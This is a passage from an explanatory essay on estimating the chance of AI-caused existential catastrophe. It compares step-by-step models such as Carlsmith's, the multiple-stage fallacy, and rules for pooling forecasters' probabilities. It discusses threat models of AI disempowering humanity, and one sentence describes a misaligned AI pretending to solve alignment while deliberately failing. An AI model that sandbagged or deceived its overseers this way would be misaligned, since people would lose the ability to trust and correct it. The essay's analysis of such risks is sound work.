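| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, although they agree exactly on three steps. He thinks the technology will probably arrive later, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. He is also more hopeful that people could correct the problem (a factor of 2), and less sure that losing power would be a catastrophe (a factor of 1.9), because the AIs' values might be only slightly wrong or even better than ours. That last difference is largely about ethics, so two people could agree on everything that will happen and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

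The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that such systems are possible, attractive to build and hard to align, compared with his 21%. But they disagreed with him mostly about the last three steps, which concern whether people would contain the damage. Their probabilities for those steps multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

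Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their bare numbers about the distant future. He had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him somewhat less worried.

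### Can multiplication make the answer too low?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is sound arithmetic, but the figures people put into it cause trouble. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* contains the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

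Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, blames it mainly on a failure to multiply conditional probabilities. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggests that Silver mistakenly pictured the Trump of 2015 facing the later stages, rather than a candidate who had already won the earlier ones. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that the 2% might still have been reasonable in 2015, since unlikely things do happen. Giving each remaining stage 50% after four successes is much harder to defend.

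The effect can be large. Suppose half of all candidates are strong and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. Before the contest starts, an unknown candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying that chance across six stages gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and it quickly approaches 90% after that. The true chance of passing all six is about 27%.

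AI could work the same way. If AI systems have proved hard to align and have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, we are probably in a world where people handle such problems badly. Someone who judges the fifth step by how competent governments seem today will give it too low a probability.

A second problem is that people dislike giving extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get above 26% for six steps, however strong the evidence. The same habit can raise the estimate of disaster. If humanity's survival requires six things to go right, and each gets 80%, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He used only three steps for disaster, at 85%, 95% and 95%.

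Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument in three steps, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%. He also wrote versions in which each step described things going well, and these gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He admits that he was used to the original six steps by then, so the agreement is weak evidence.

The third problem is that the outcome can happen even if some of the steps don't. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he says he doesn't think such scenarios make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%. These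 figures don't include the risk from people deliberately using AI to do harm.

One commenter there objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that the disaster won't happen, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but replied that only the evidence about the steps could settle it. That seems right, because we have good reason to be more than 95% confident that most imaginable disasters won't happen. A forecaster in the same discussion defended breaking questions into steps, at least in geopolitics. For example, people tend to overestimate the chance that a border clash leads to war, and thinking about each step that would have to come in between usually corrects this.

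Listing many routes to a disaster can produce the opposite error and make the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent ways AI could kill everyone and gives each a 3% chance because it seems unlikely but possible. The chance that at least one happens is then 26%. If the right figure for each was 0.3%, that chance should have been 3%.

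### Does uncertainty about the steps dissolve the risk?

Another criticism of Carlsmith's method is that a single figure for each step hides how unsure people are about it. A health economist who posts as Froolow developed this argument in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a contest on AI forecasts. He surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, which removed Carlsmith's first step, and he added a step to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose.

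The average answers to the steps multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. So breaking up the question did go with lower answers, but the difference was modest. (Respondents saw both kinds of question and may have tried to make their answers agree.)

Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. For each step, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times to get a spread of possible risks. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline estimate was 1.6%, the average on the log-odds scale converted back to a probability.

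Most of the results are low because one low answer greatly reduces the product, and a high answer can't raise it again. Four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth step at 10% reduces this to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% leaves it unchanged.

The main objection is that the probability of the catastrophe is still the plain average, so a small chance of living in a very dangerous world can account for most of that probability. The plain average of Froolow's 5,000 results is about 9.6%, six times his headline figure.

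Froolow replied that any average is a poor substitute for the whole spread, and that in practice we should find out which kind of world we live in. This is good advice for a foundation, which could plan differently for the two cases. But someone who has to give a single probability still needs the plain average.

Even 9.6% is probably too low for these respondents, because picking each step's probability from a different person ignores how each person's answers are related. One commenter imagined two people, one who gives each of the six steps 10% and one who gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick each step's probability at random from one or the other, the average falls to 2.6%. This is the failure to condition again, since a person who is right to be pessimistic about one step is more likely to be right about the next.

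Froolow checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The average was then 17.3%, close to the 18.7% he had started with, so his method barely changed the expected risk until it multiplied answers from different respondents.

### What a well-read non-specialist did

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) is an unusually full example of an outsider building his own estimate step by step. Alexander isn't a typical outsider, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. But he says he doesn't understand technical alignment work well enough to see its flaws.

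He first gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 75% chance by 2045. Next he estimates the delay before a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks the delay is 50% likely to be under ten years and 75% likely to be under fifty.

If companies took only the care that ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he thinks the first AIs past that point would have a 50% chance of wanting to eliminate humanity. Given the effort companies actually make, he puts the chance at 20%. Much of his optimism comes from the hope that AI will be able to solve the alignment problem before it can destroy us. Millions of copies of a system no smarter than the best human researchers might be enough to solve it. But a system with bad aims could pretend to work on the problem while deliberately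 failing.

If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a further 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. Adding this to the first risk gives

20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%.

His stated p(doom) of 20% is therefore less than half of what his figures imply for existential catastrophe in the wider sense. He also gives no date for the 20%. If the delay doesn't depend on when capable AI arrives, his figures imply at least a 56% chance (75% × 75%) of passing the point of no return by 2095. The chance of extinction by 2100 is then at least 11%, if the AIs act within a few years of that point.

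He also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. He had settled on 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. If a pause removed the danger, a 40% chance of one should lower his figure to 12%. He gives two good reasons for not lowering it that far. A pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, and it would mostly delay the danger. But he admits that he may also be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. He recalls in *The Extinction Tournament* that he had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

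### Knowing that you don't know

Alexander is more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, and he suspects this is because he knows less than they do. That would normally be a reason to move towards their view, but ordinary people, most AI experts and common sense are all on the other side, and he gives the two sides about equal weight. He therefore describes himself as "in the odd position of knowing that I'm ignorant here" and unable to adjust in either direction.

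However, giving both groups equal weight doesn't always justify keeping his estimate. If they deserve the same trust and his own view deserves little, he should move to a point between them, so he can keep his number only if it is already near the middle. Suppose the pessimists are at 60% and everyone else is at 3%. The midpoint in log-odds is about 18%, so someone at 20% hardly has to move. If the groups are instead at 25% and 5%, like the safety leaders and the AI researchers in the surveys, the midpoint is about 12%, and someone at 20% should lower his estimate.

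His ignorance should still affect how easily he changes his mind. Someone who reached 20% by balancing the views of two groups should change his estimate a lot if he learns that one group is more reliable. Someone who reached 20% by understanding the techniques has less reason to change his estimate when he learns this.

### What an outsider can do with the steps

Breaking up the question lets an outsider follow Lewis's suggestion and defer part by part. Alexander mostly takes his dates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and sides with its more cautious forecasts. He relies on his own judgement about whether a company's chief executive could secretly train an AI to make himself dictator. He compares the executive to a hospital chief who needs the doctors to murder his enemies, and thinks too many people would have to keep the secret. An outsider can assess that comparison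 without knowing any machine learning.

Steps also make it easier to update an estimate in response to news. A reader in late 2026 might think Carlsmith's first two steps are now about 95% likely each. With his other 2021 figures unchanged, the overall estimate becomes 9%. But if advanced AI arrives earlier, the probability of the third step should probably rise too, because there is less time to prepare.

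Breaking the question into steps doesn't give an outsider the missing expertise. Garfinkel gave the third step 15% and Kokotajlo gave it 75%, and that difference alone changes the total by a factor of five. An outsider who can't judge how hard alignment is still has to decide whom to trust about it, though the decision now affects only one part of the estimate.

Small errors can also build up when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of six probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the final estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If all six errors lean the same way, as a generally hopeful or fearful person's might, the estimate will be wrong by a factor of 64. Neither figure accounts for the chance that the list of steps is wrong.

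People can also easily choose steps that fit an answer they already have. One safeguard is to write down the overall probability first, estimate the steps without looking at it, and then compare the two results. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have had good reasons for the difference. A newcomer who finds such a gap should work out whether it comes from a route the steps leave out, a failure to imagine the earlier steps coming true, or an overall number taken from someone else.

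## How should conflicting estimates be combined into one?

An outsider who breaks the question into steps adds one more estimate to the published ones. Combining them all into a single number requires a pooling rule, a fixed method for combining several people's probabilities. The choice of rule hardly matters for most everyday questions, but for extinction it can change the combined estimate by a factor of six or more.

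In an example from Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a meteorologist has to tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami, and three equally trusted weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is 25%, the arithmetic mean is 35%, and the geometric mean of the odds, another common rule, gives 31%. The governor would probably make the same decision with any of these combined estimates.

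In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The arithmetic mean of these two medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

### What each rule does

The arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, and a more trusted source can have a larger one:

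p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The geometric mean of odds does the same with log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)).

For two equally trusted sources, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Pooling odds of 1 to 4 (20%) and 1 to 832 (0.12%) gives about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The table shows the results of pooling 20% with various second estimates.

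| Second estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

Once the second estimate is below about 1%, lowering it further barely changes the arithmetic mean but keeps reducing the geometric mean of odds.

The median is a sensible way to summarise a survey because it limits the effect of a few extreme estimates, but it can jump when people fall into two camps of similar size. If 51 people say 20% and 50 say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If one of the 51 changes sides, the median drops to 0.12%.

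### The case for averaging log-odds

Neyman's thesis defends this rule with the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a 0.04% chance, splitting the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same for the second bed. Anyone who hears both reports should be nearly sure that the monster is under the third. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed only 50%, but averaging log-odds gives it about 95%, because a near-zero probability from one expert lowers the log-odds average much more than the arithmetic mean.

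A very low estimate deserves that much influence if it comes from someone who has checked whether the danger exists. It isn't clear that AI sceptics have done this. Many of their low numbers come from a general expectation that the world changes slowly, which the concerned group knows about and rejects.

Averaging log-odds also gives the same result whether the reader pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose researchers publish a finding that everyone agrees is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The 20% estimate should rise to 71% and the 0.12% estimate to 1.2%. Averaging log-odds gives 15% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 53% if the reader pools first and 36% if the reader updates first.

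This argument is weaker than it seems, because the finding should also change how much the reader trusts each side. The concerned group would have thought the finding about 2.8 times as likely as the sceptics would. A reader who began with equal weights should therefore move to 73% for the concerned group and 27% for the sceptics. With those weights, the arithmetic mean of the new estimates is 53%, the same as the result of averaging first and then updating.

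Results on real forecasts are a better argument for averaging log-odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites work by Ville Satopää and colleagues and by Jaime Sevilla in which this method performed very well, and Sevilla recommends it as the default. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, it had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better).

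That is a modest advantage on ordinary questions. It may exist partly because averaging log-odds produces more extreme answers, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. If forecasters are overconfident about AI, the same tendency would make the combined estimate worse.

### The case for averaging probabilities

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean by assuming that only one expert deserves complete deference and the reader can't tell which. Sevilla makes a similar exception for models whose assumptions can't all be true.

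The model fits the dispute over AI fairly well, because the two sides of the adversarial collaboration differ mainly in how they think the world works. If the concerned group is right about that, the sceptics' 0.12% comes from a mistaken view of the world, not a small error in measuring the same risk, and there is no particular reason to expect the true probability to be near 1.7%.

Averaging log-odds can also give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. In the post's example, exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but averaging log-odds gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A reader can rescale the numbers to sum to 100%, but then the estimate for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

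No formula avoids both this problem and the one with new evidence, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). Some statisticians think this matters little, because a pooled estimate isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

An unreliable source can distort the result more when log-odds are averaged, because log-odds have no lower limit. The forecasting group Samotsvety used averages of log-odds to estimate the chance that various events will kill over a million people in any one of the next ten years. Its three forecasts for an alien invasion were 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%, and the pooled figure was 0.00014%. Without the lowest forecast, the pooled figure would have been 0.003%, more than twenty times as high.

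The group's six forecasts for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. These pool to 9.7%, with a median of 13% and a mean of 17%, so the choice of rule matters much less when no forecast is tiny.

But the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, as a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* pointed out. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which could make the ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine base their estimates on how rare a sequence of that length should be, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The ten estimates are the same in both cases,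 so no formula that uses only the estimates can give the right answer in both.

A reader should settle on a probability first and then multiply it by what is at stake, because high stakes don't make a worried expert any more likely to be right. This counts against another argument in the post for averaging probabilities, which is that they are the right scale for decisions.

For AI, averaging log-odds seems to suit estimates from people who share a view of the world. If their estimates still differ, say 10% and 25%, they are probably making ordinary errors of judgement, which tend to cancel out in the average. The arithmetic mean makes more sense for combining camps with incompatible views, one of which may simply be right, weighting each camp's estimate by how likely that camp is to be right.

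### Estimates of zero

A probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single zero makes the pooled estimate zero, even if a thousand other people say 50%. Likewise, a single answer of 100% makes the pooled estimate 100%. Seven forecasters in the 2022 tournament did put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero.

An analyst can replace each zero with a very small number, but the result of averaging log-odds then depends on that number. Suppose nine people say 5% and one says zero. Averaging log-odds gives 2.7% if the zero becomes 0.01%, 1.7% if it becomes one in a million, and 0.9% if it becomes one in a billion. In all three cases, the arithmetic mean is 4.5% and the median is 5%.

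Someone who answers zero may mean "too small to bother with", or may have rounded down from 0.4%. It is best to ask which. If that isn't possible, the median is a reasonable choice because it doesn't require replacing the zero with an invented number.

### When the pooled answer should be more extreme

All these rules give an answer between the lowest estimate and the highest, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, two experts estimate the chance that a coin will land heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, so both start at 50%. If they see the same practice toss land heads, they should both move to 67%, and so should anyone who listens to them. If they see different tosses and both land heads, each expert should still say 67%, but the listener now has two pieces of evidence and should say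 75%.

Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing. Write L for the average log-odds of the experts and L₀ for the log-odds they started from before they saw any evidence. The extremized estimate is

L₀ + k(L − L₀),

where k is 1 if the experts all have the same information, and larger if they have different information. The thesis reports that a factor of about 2 worked well on real-world data.

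Extremizing pushes an estimate further from the probability the experts started with, so the common description of it as pushing away from 50% is right only if they started at 50%. Suppose the average estimate of extinction is 5% and k is 2. If the experts started at 50%, their evidence lowered the probability, and extremizing lowers it further, to 0.3%. If they started at 1%, their evidence raised it, and extremizing raises it further, to 22%.

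In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that works reasonably well even when the aggregator doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. They studied forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, and assumed that each extra expert adds less than the one before. They recommend a factor of about 1.7 when there are many experts. But they also proved that no fixed factor does well both when the experts have identical information and when they have entirely separate information.

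Nobody knows whether specialists on extinction from AI share a starting point, or what it is, and most of them have read the same arguments. An outsider should therefore not adjust the pooled estimate.

### Treating each estimate as evidence

A strict Bayesian, who treats an expert's number as evidence like any other, would skip the averaging and update their own odds:

new odds = old odds × P(statement | catastrophe) / P(statement | no catastrophe).

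Suppose a reader who puts the risk at 20% learns that a group with a good forecasting record puts it below 1%. If the group would give such a low number 95% of the time when no catastrophe is coming and only 5% of the time when one is, the reader's estimate should fall to 1.3%. But the group may tend to overlook dangers that have no precedent. If it would give such a low number 60% of the time even when a catastrophe is coming, the reader's estimate should fall only to 14%.

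This method is right in principle and can handle biased or overconfident experts and experts who copy one another, but it needs a great deal of information. The 5% or 60% would have to come from many cases in which a catastrophe of this kind was coming and somebody recorded the group's forecast. With several experts, the reader also needs to know how often they make the same mistake at the same time. Clemen and Winkler (1999) note in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* that experts' judgements are especially valuable where hard data are scarce. Unfortunately, data about the experts are also scarcest on those subjects.

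Simpler versions of the method avoid this by making assumptions. *Combining Expert Judgments*, an early paper on the Bayesian approach, shows that a decision maker should multiply their own probability by a calibrated expert's and rescale the result. For a yes-or-no question, this means multiplying the two people's odds. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, show that rules of this kind agree with Bayes' theorem if the likelihoods take a particular simple form. For example, someone must be four times as likely to state odds of 1 to 4 on an event if it won't happen as if it will.

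*Updating on the evidence of others* describes the rule, known as upco, as effectively adding the other person's evidence to one's own, and argues that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. Upco can give a badly wrong answer when there is no separate evidence to add. If two people each give a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six, multiplying their odds of 1 to 5 gives 1 to 25, or about 4%. Likewise, if two people each put extinction at 20%, their estimates would combine to about 6%. That would be correct if both had started at 50% and found separate reasons for doubt, but absurd if both had started at 1% and become more worried.

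### How one student got 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published two attempts to combine his own estimate with other people's. In June 2025, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, worked through eleven claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as that advanced AI isn't coming soon or that AI won't try to take over. The list came from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. The probabilities that Robins gave these claims implied a 37.5% chance of doom, which he called his "inside view" and which is close to an independent impression. (An early version of the post had 30.63% here, hence the lower figure in its title.)

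That seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three factors. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem to be worried either. The result was

37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.38%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, whereas a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. Applied to the odds, they would have given 5.1%. A commenter noticed that multiplying the probability also meant the final answer could never exceed 9%, even if the eleven claims had made doom certain. The factors also overlap, since humanity's long survival is probably one reason superforecasters aren't worried.

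The factor of 0.2 didn't depend on what the superforecasters estimated. Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as giving 80% of the weight to an estimate of zero, so Robins would have got the same answer whether the superforecasters had said 1% or one in a billion.

His number also rose from 3% to 8% in a debate that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. With the original factors, reaching 8% would have required an independent impression of 89%.

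In August 2026, Robins called the old method completely wrong in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He dropped the factor for failed predictions because most of them came from cranks and zealots, whereas the people worried about AI include leading scientists. He also reasoned that nobody could be around to observe an earlier extinction. He decided that it had been naive to take comfort from developers and officials, since they could miss a danger or see it and carry on, and many of them were no longer silent. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for the US government to help slow AI progress.

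He still wanted to take account of the superforecasters, but concluded that Bayes' theorem alone couldn't tell him how far to move towards them. He gave them 60% of the weight and kept 40% for his independent impression, which had risen to 42.22%. Their median was 0.88%, so the calculation was

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 16.89% + 0.53% = 17.42%.

Robins acknowledges that most of the rise from 3.38% comes from the change of method. The old factors would have turned his new impression into 3.8%, so new evidence explains little of the rise. He also acknowledges that both the 60% and the choice of a linear average are largely arbitrary.

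The same weights give a much lower answer on the log-odds scale. In base 10, the log-odds of 42.22% are −0.14 and those of 0.88% are −2.05, so the pooled figure is

0.4 × (−0.14) + 0.6 × (−2.05) = −1.29,

which means odds of about 1 to 19, or 4.9%. Robins gives most of the weight to the superforecasters in both calculations. In the first, however, nearly all of the final number comes from his own estimate.

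The two inputs describe different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance, by 2050, of a catastrophe, which most people could survive. Robins mentions a narrow meaning of doom, extinction, and a wider one that includes a permanent dictatorship, which needn't kill anyone. His date is probably 2040, because his first claim is about AI arriving by then and he describes his own risk by 2050 as "more than 42%". If the 0.88% assumes only one scenario, either slow or rapid AI progress, as the experts' figures from the same Forecasting Research Institute survey do, Robins would also have to allow for the other.

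The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. The superforecasters' extinction figure used for the last row is a rough guess, made by multiplying 0.88% by the ratio of their 2022 median for extinction to their 2022 median for catastrophe.

| Superforecasters' figure | Their weight | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88% (catastrophe by 2050) | 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
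| 0.88% (catastrophe by 2050) | 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.88% (catastrophe by 2050) | 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| 2.4% (catastrophe by 2100) | 60% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.16% (extinction by 2050) | 60% | 17.0% | 1.8% |

Robins has some justification for averaging probabilities, since his situation resembles the case in which one source may simply be right. He says he would defer almost completely to the superforecasters if they were perfectly calibrated, but he suspects that they neglect AI risk. Even if the superforecasters are wrong, though, Robins may be wrong too. The median expert on the same panel gave 5% by 2050, assuming rapid progress. If Robins moved half of the 40% weight on his own estimate to that figure, his total would fall from 17.4% to 10%.

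### What to do whatever the formula

Before pooling estimates, a reader should convert them to the same outcome and date, and leave out any that can't be converted, because an average of mismatched estimates isn't the probability of any definite event. Averaging can also hide the mismatch, since the result may look stable. In the table, replacing the superforecasters' figure with one fifteen times as large barely changes the average.

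Grouping sources that share information also helps, because it keeps a popular argument from counting once for every person who repeats it. Suppose a reader has five estimates of the same outcome. Three come from safety researchers who learned the subject from one another (20%, 25% and 30%), one from a survey of AI researchers (5%) and one from superforecasters (0.4%). The reader can pool all five, or first replace the safety researchers' three estimates with a single estimate of 25%.

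| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate estimates | 16% | 20% | 8.6% |
| Three groups | 10% | 5% | 4.0% |

Grouping lowers the median by a factor of four and roughly halves the geometric mean of odds. The groups needn't have equal weights, but the reader should choose the weights rather than let them depend on how many members of each group have published an estimate.

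When several people have broken the question into steps, it is better to pool their final answers than their estimates for each step. Averaging the steps first can make the combined estimate too low, just as Froolow's mixing of different people's answers did.

Anyone who publishes a pooled estimate should say how much it would change under another reasonable pooling rule. Robins could have reported that his estimate was about 17% if he averaged probabilities and about 5% if he averaged log-odds, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters in both cases. This would have shown readers that the two decimal places in 17.42% were meaningless and that much of the estimate depended on the choice of formula.

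## Can any number be reliable for something that has never happened?

Averaging people's estimates helps only if the estimates contain some information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust their judgement. For extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think there are no relevant frequencies and no adequate theory, which leaves only judgement.

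### Asteroids, terrorism and AI

Car insurers estimate risk from how frequently similar drivers in the same city have had accidents. Those drivers are the reference class. Another reasonable choice of class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a probability that comes from theory is Sherlock Holmes, who announces before a stakeout that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching his man. He has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and he calculates the probability from that.

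Asteroid researchers can use both frequencies and theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but thousands of small ones have hit the Earth, and researchers can extrapolate from them to larger impacts that nobody has observed. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Part of the answer still rests on judgement because, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid.

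Terrorism is a harder case. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law, meaning that deadlier attacks become rarer at a steady rate. When titotal extended this pattern to an attack that kills everyone, the result was a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude in death toll and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the probability of larger attacks fell even slightly faster than the power law predicts, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

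The same exercise wouldn't work for AI, which has killed too few people to show a pattern. Even a clear pattern would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about. Forecasters have tried other reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Some forecasters have also tried theory, assuming that a human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That might help them estimate when such an AI will arrive, but not whether people will lose control of it.

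A reader of the essay commented that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, also lacks a natural baseline, meaning the chance of a disaster if people do nothing. If people did nothing, there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. So it is unclear how much safety work a "business as usual" estimate should assume.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments using extinction forecasts to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes the public an explanation and "an expert felt it was 10%" isn't one. They don't object to people making the forecasts as an academic exercise or using them in private decisions. The objection itself seems right, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and another reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

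### Does a one-off event have a probability?

On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, so an event that can happen only once has no probability. Scott Alexander argues against this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander's simplest argument is that numbers are clearer than words. If engineers conclude that people are "unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050, they could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. He also denies that giving a number implies special knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. The 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

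Alexander also gives the example of the forecasting group Samotsvety putting the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. If the group is well calibrated, an oil trader who relies on its numbers will do better over time than one who relies on random numbers. He suggests that people who still refuse to call 17% a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

The need to make decisions is another reason to accept such probabilities. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that rough numbers are unavoidable when we must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent a disaster and would cost a thousandth as much as the disaster. Anyone who weighs costs against benefits and rejects the measure is acting as if the disaster's probability is below 0.1%, even if they never mention a number.

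These arguments show that a probability of extinction from AI is meaningful, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but not that anybody's probability is accurate. Rejecting the safety measure implies a probability below 0.1%, but it doesn't show whether the right one is 0.01% or one in a billion. We have reason to trust the 17% because people can check many forecasts like it. Alexander wants his 20% for AI destroying all humans by 2100 treated the same way, but nobody has checked forecasts of that kind. He accepts that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about politics.

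Judgement can still be informative about something that hasn't happened yet. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. But forecasters of extinction from AI have none of the engineers' advantages. The engineers knew the parts, rockets had failed before, and Feynman spoke to them after the *Challenger* disaster.

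### How one rule gives both 51% and 0.025%

Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. But this figure depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they treat "AI kills everyone", "AI kills some people" and "AI kills nobody" as equally likely, the chance that AI kills everyone is 33%.

In practice, as Alexander points out, everyone knows something. Most technologies haven't destroyed the world, though AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to turn a record like that into a probability. If something hasn't happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next m years at

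m/(n + m + 1).

The rule assumes that the annual probability q never changes and that, before any evidence, every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n years without the event is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m years without it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that n years without the event are followed by another m. Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule.

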